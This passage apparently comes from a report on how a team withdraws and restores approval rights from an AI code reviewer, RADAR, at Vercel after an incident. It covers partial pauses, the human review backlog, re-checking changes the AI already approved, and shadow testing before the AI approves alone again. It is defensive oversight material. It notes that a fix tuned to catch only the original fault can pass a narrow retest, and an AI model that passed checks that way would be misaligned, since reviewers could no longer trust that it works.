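The team can withdraw approval from only some of the work. After an incident, RADAR can pause a single source of changes and leave the others running, and it permanently blocks some sources. People are more willing to use a narrow response like this. But if the reviewer itself has changed or failed, the fault could affect any type of work, so all approvals should stop.

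Withdrawing AI approval also requires people who can take over the reviews. Vercel's codebase receives over 400 changes a week, and ending AI approval would send more than 230 of them back to human reviewers. If those reviewers would approve the backlog without properly checking it, delaying the less urgent changes is safer.

The team should then re-examine similar changes that the AI has already approved, because the same fault may be live elsewhere. Before letting the AI approve changes alone again, the team should test it on new faults of the kind that got through, then run it silently alongside human reviewers for a few weeks. Testing it only on the original fault would show little, since someone has probably just adjusted the prompt to catch that one.
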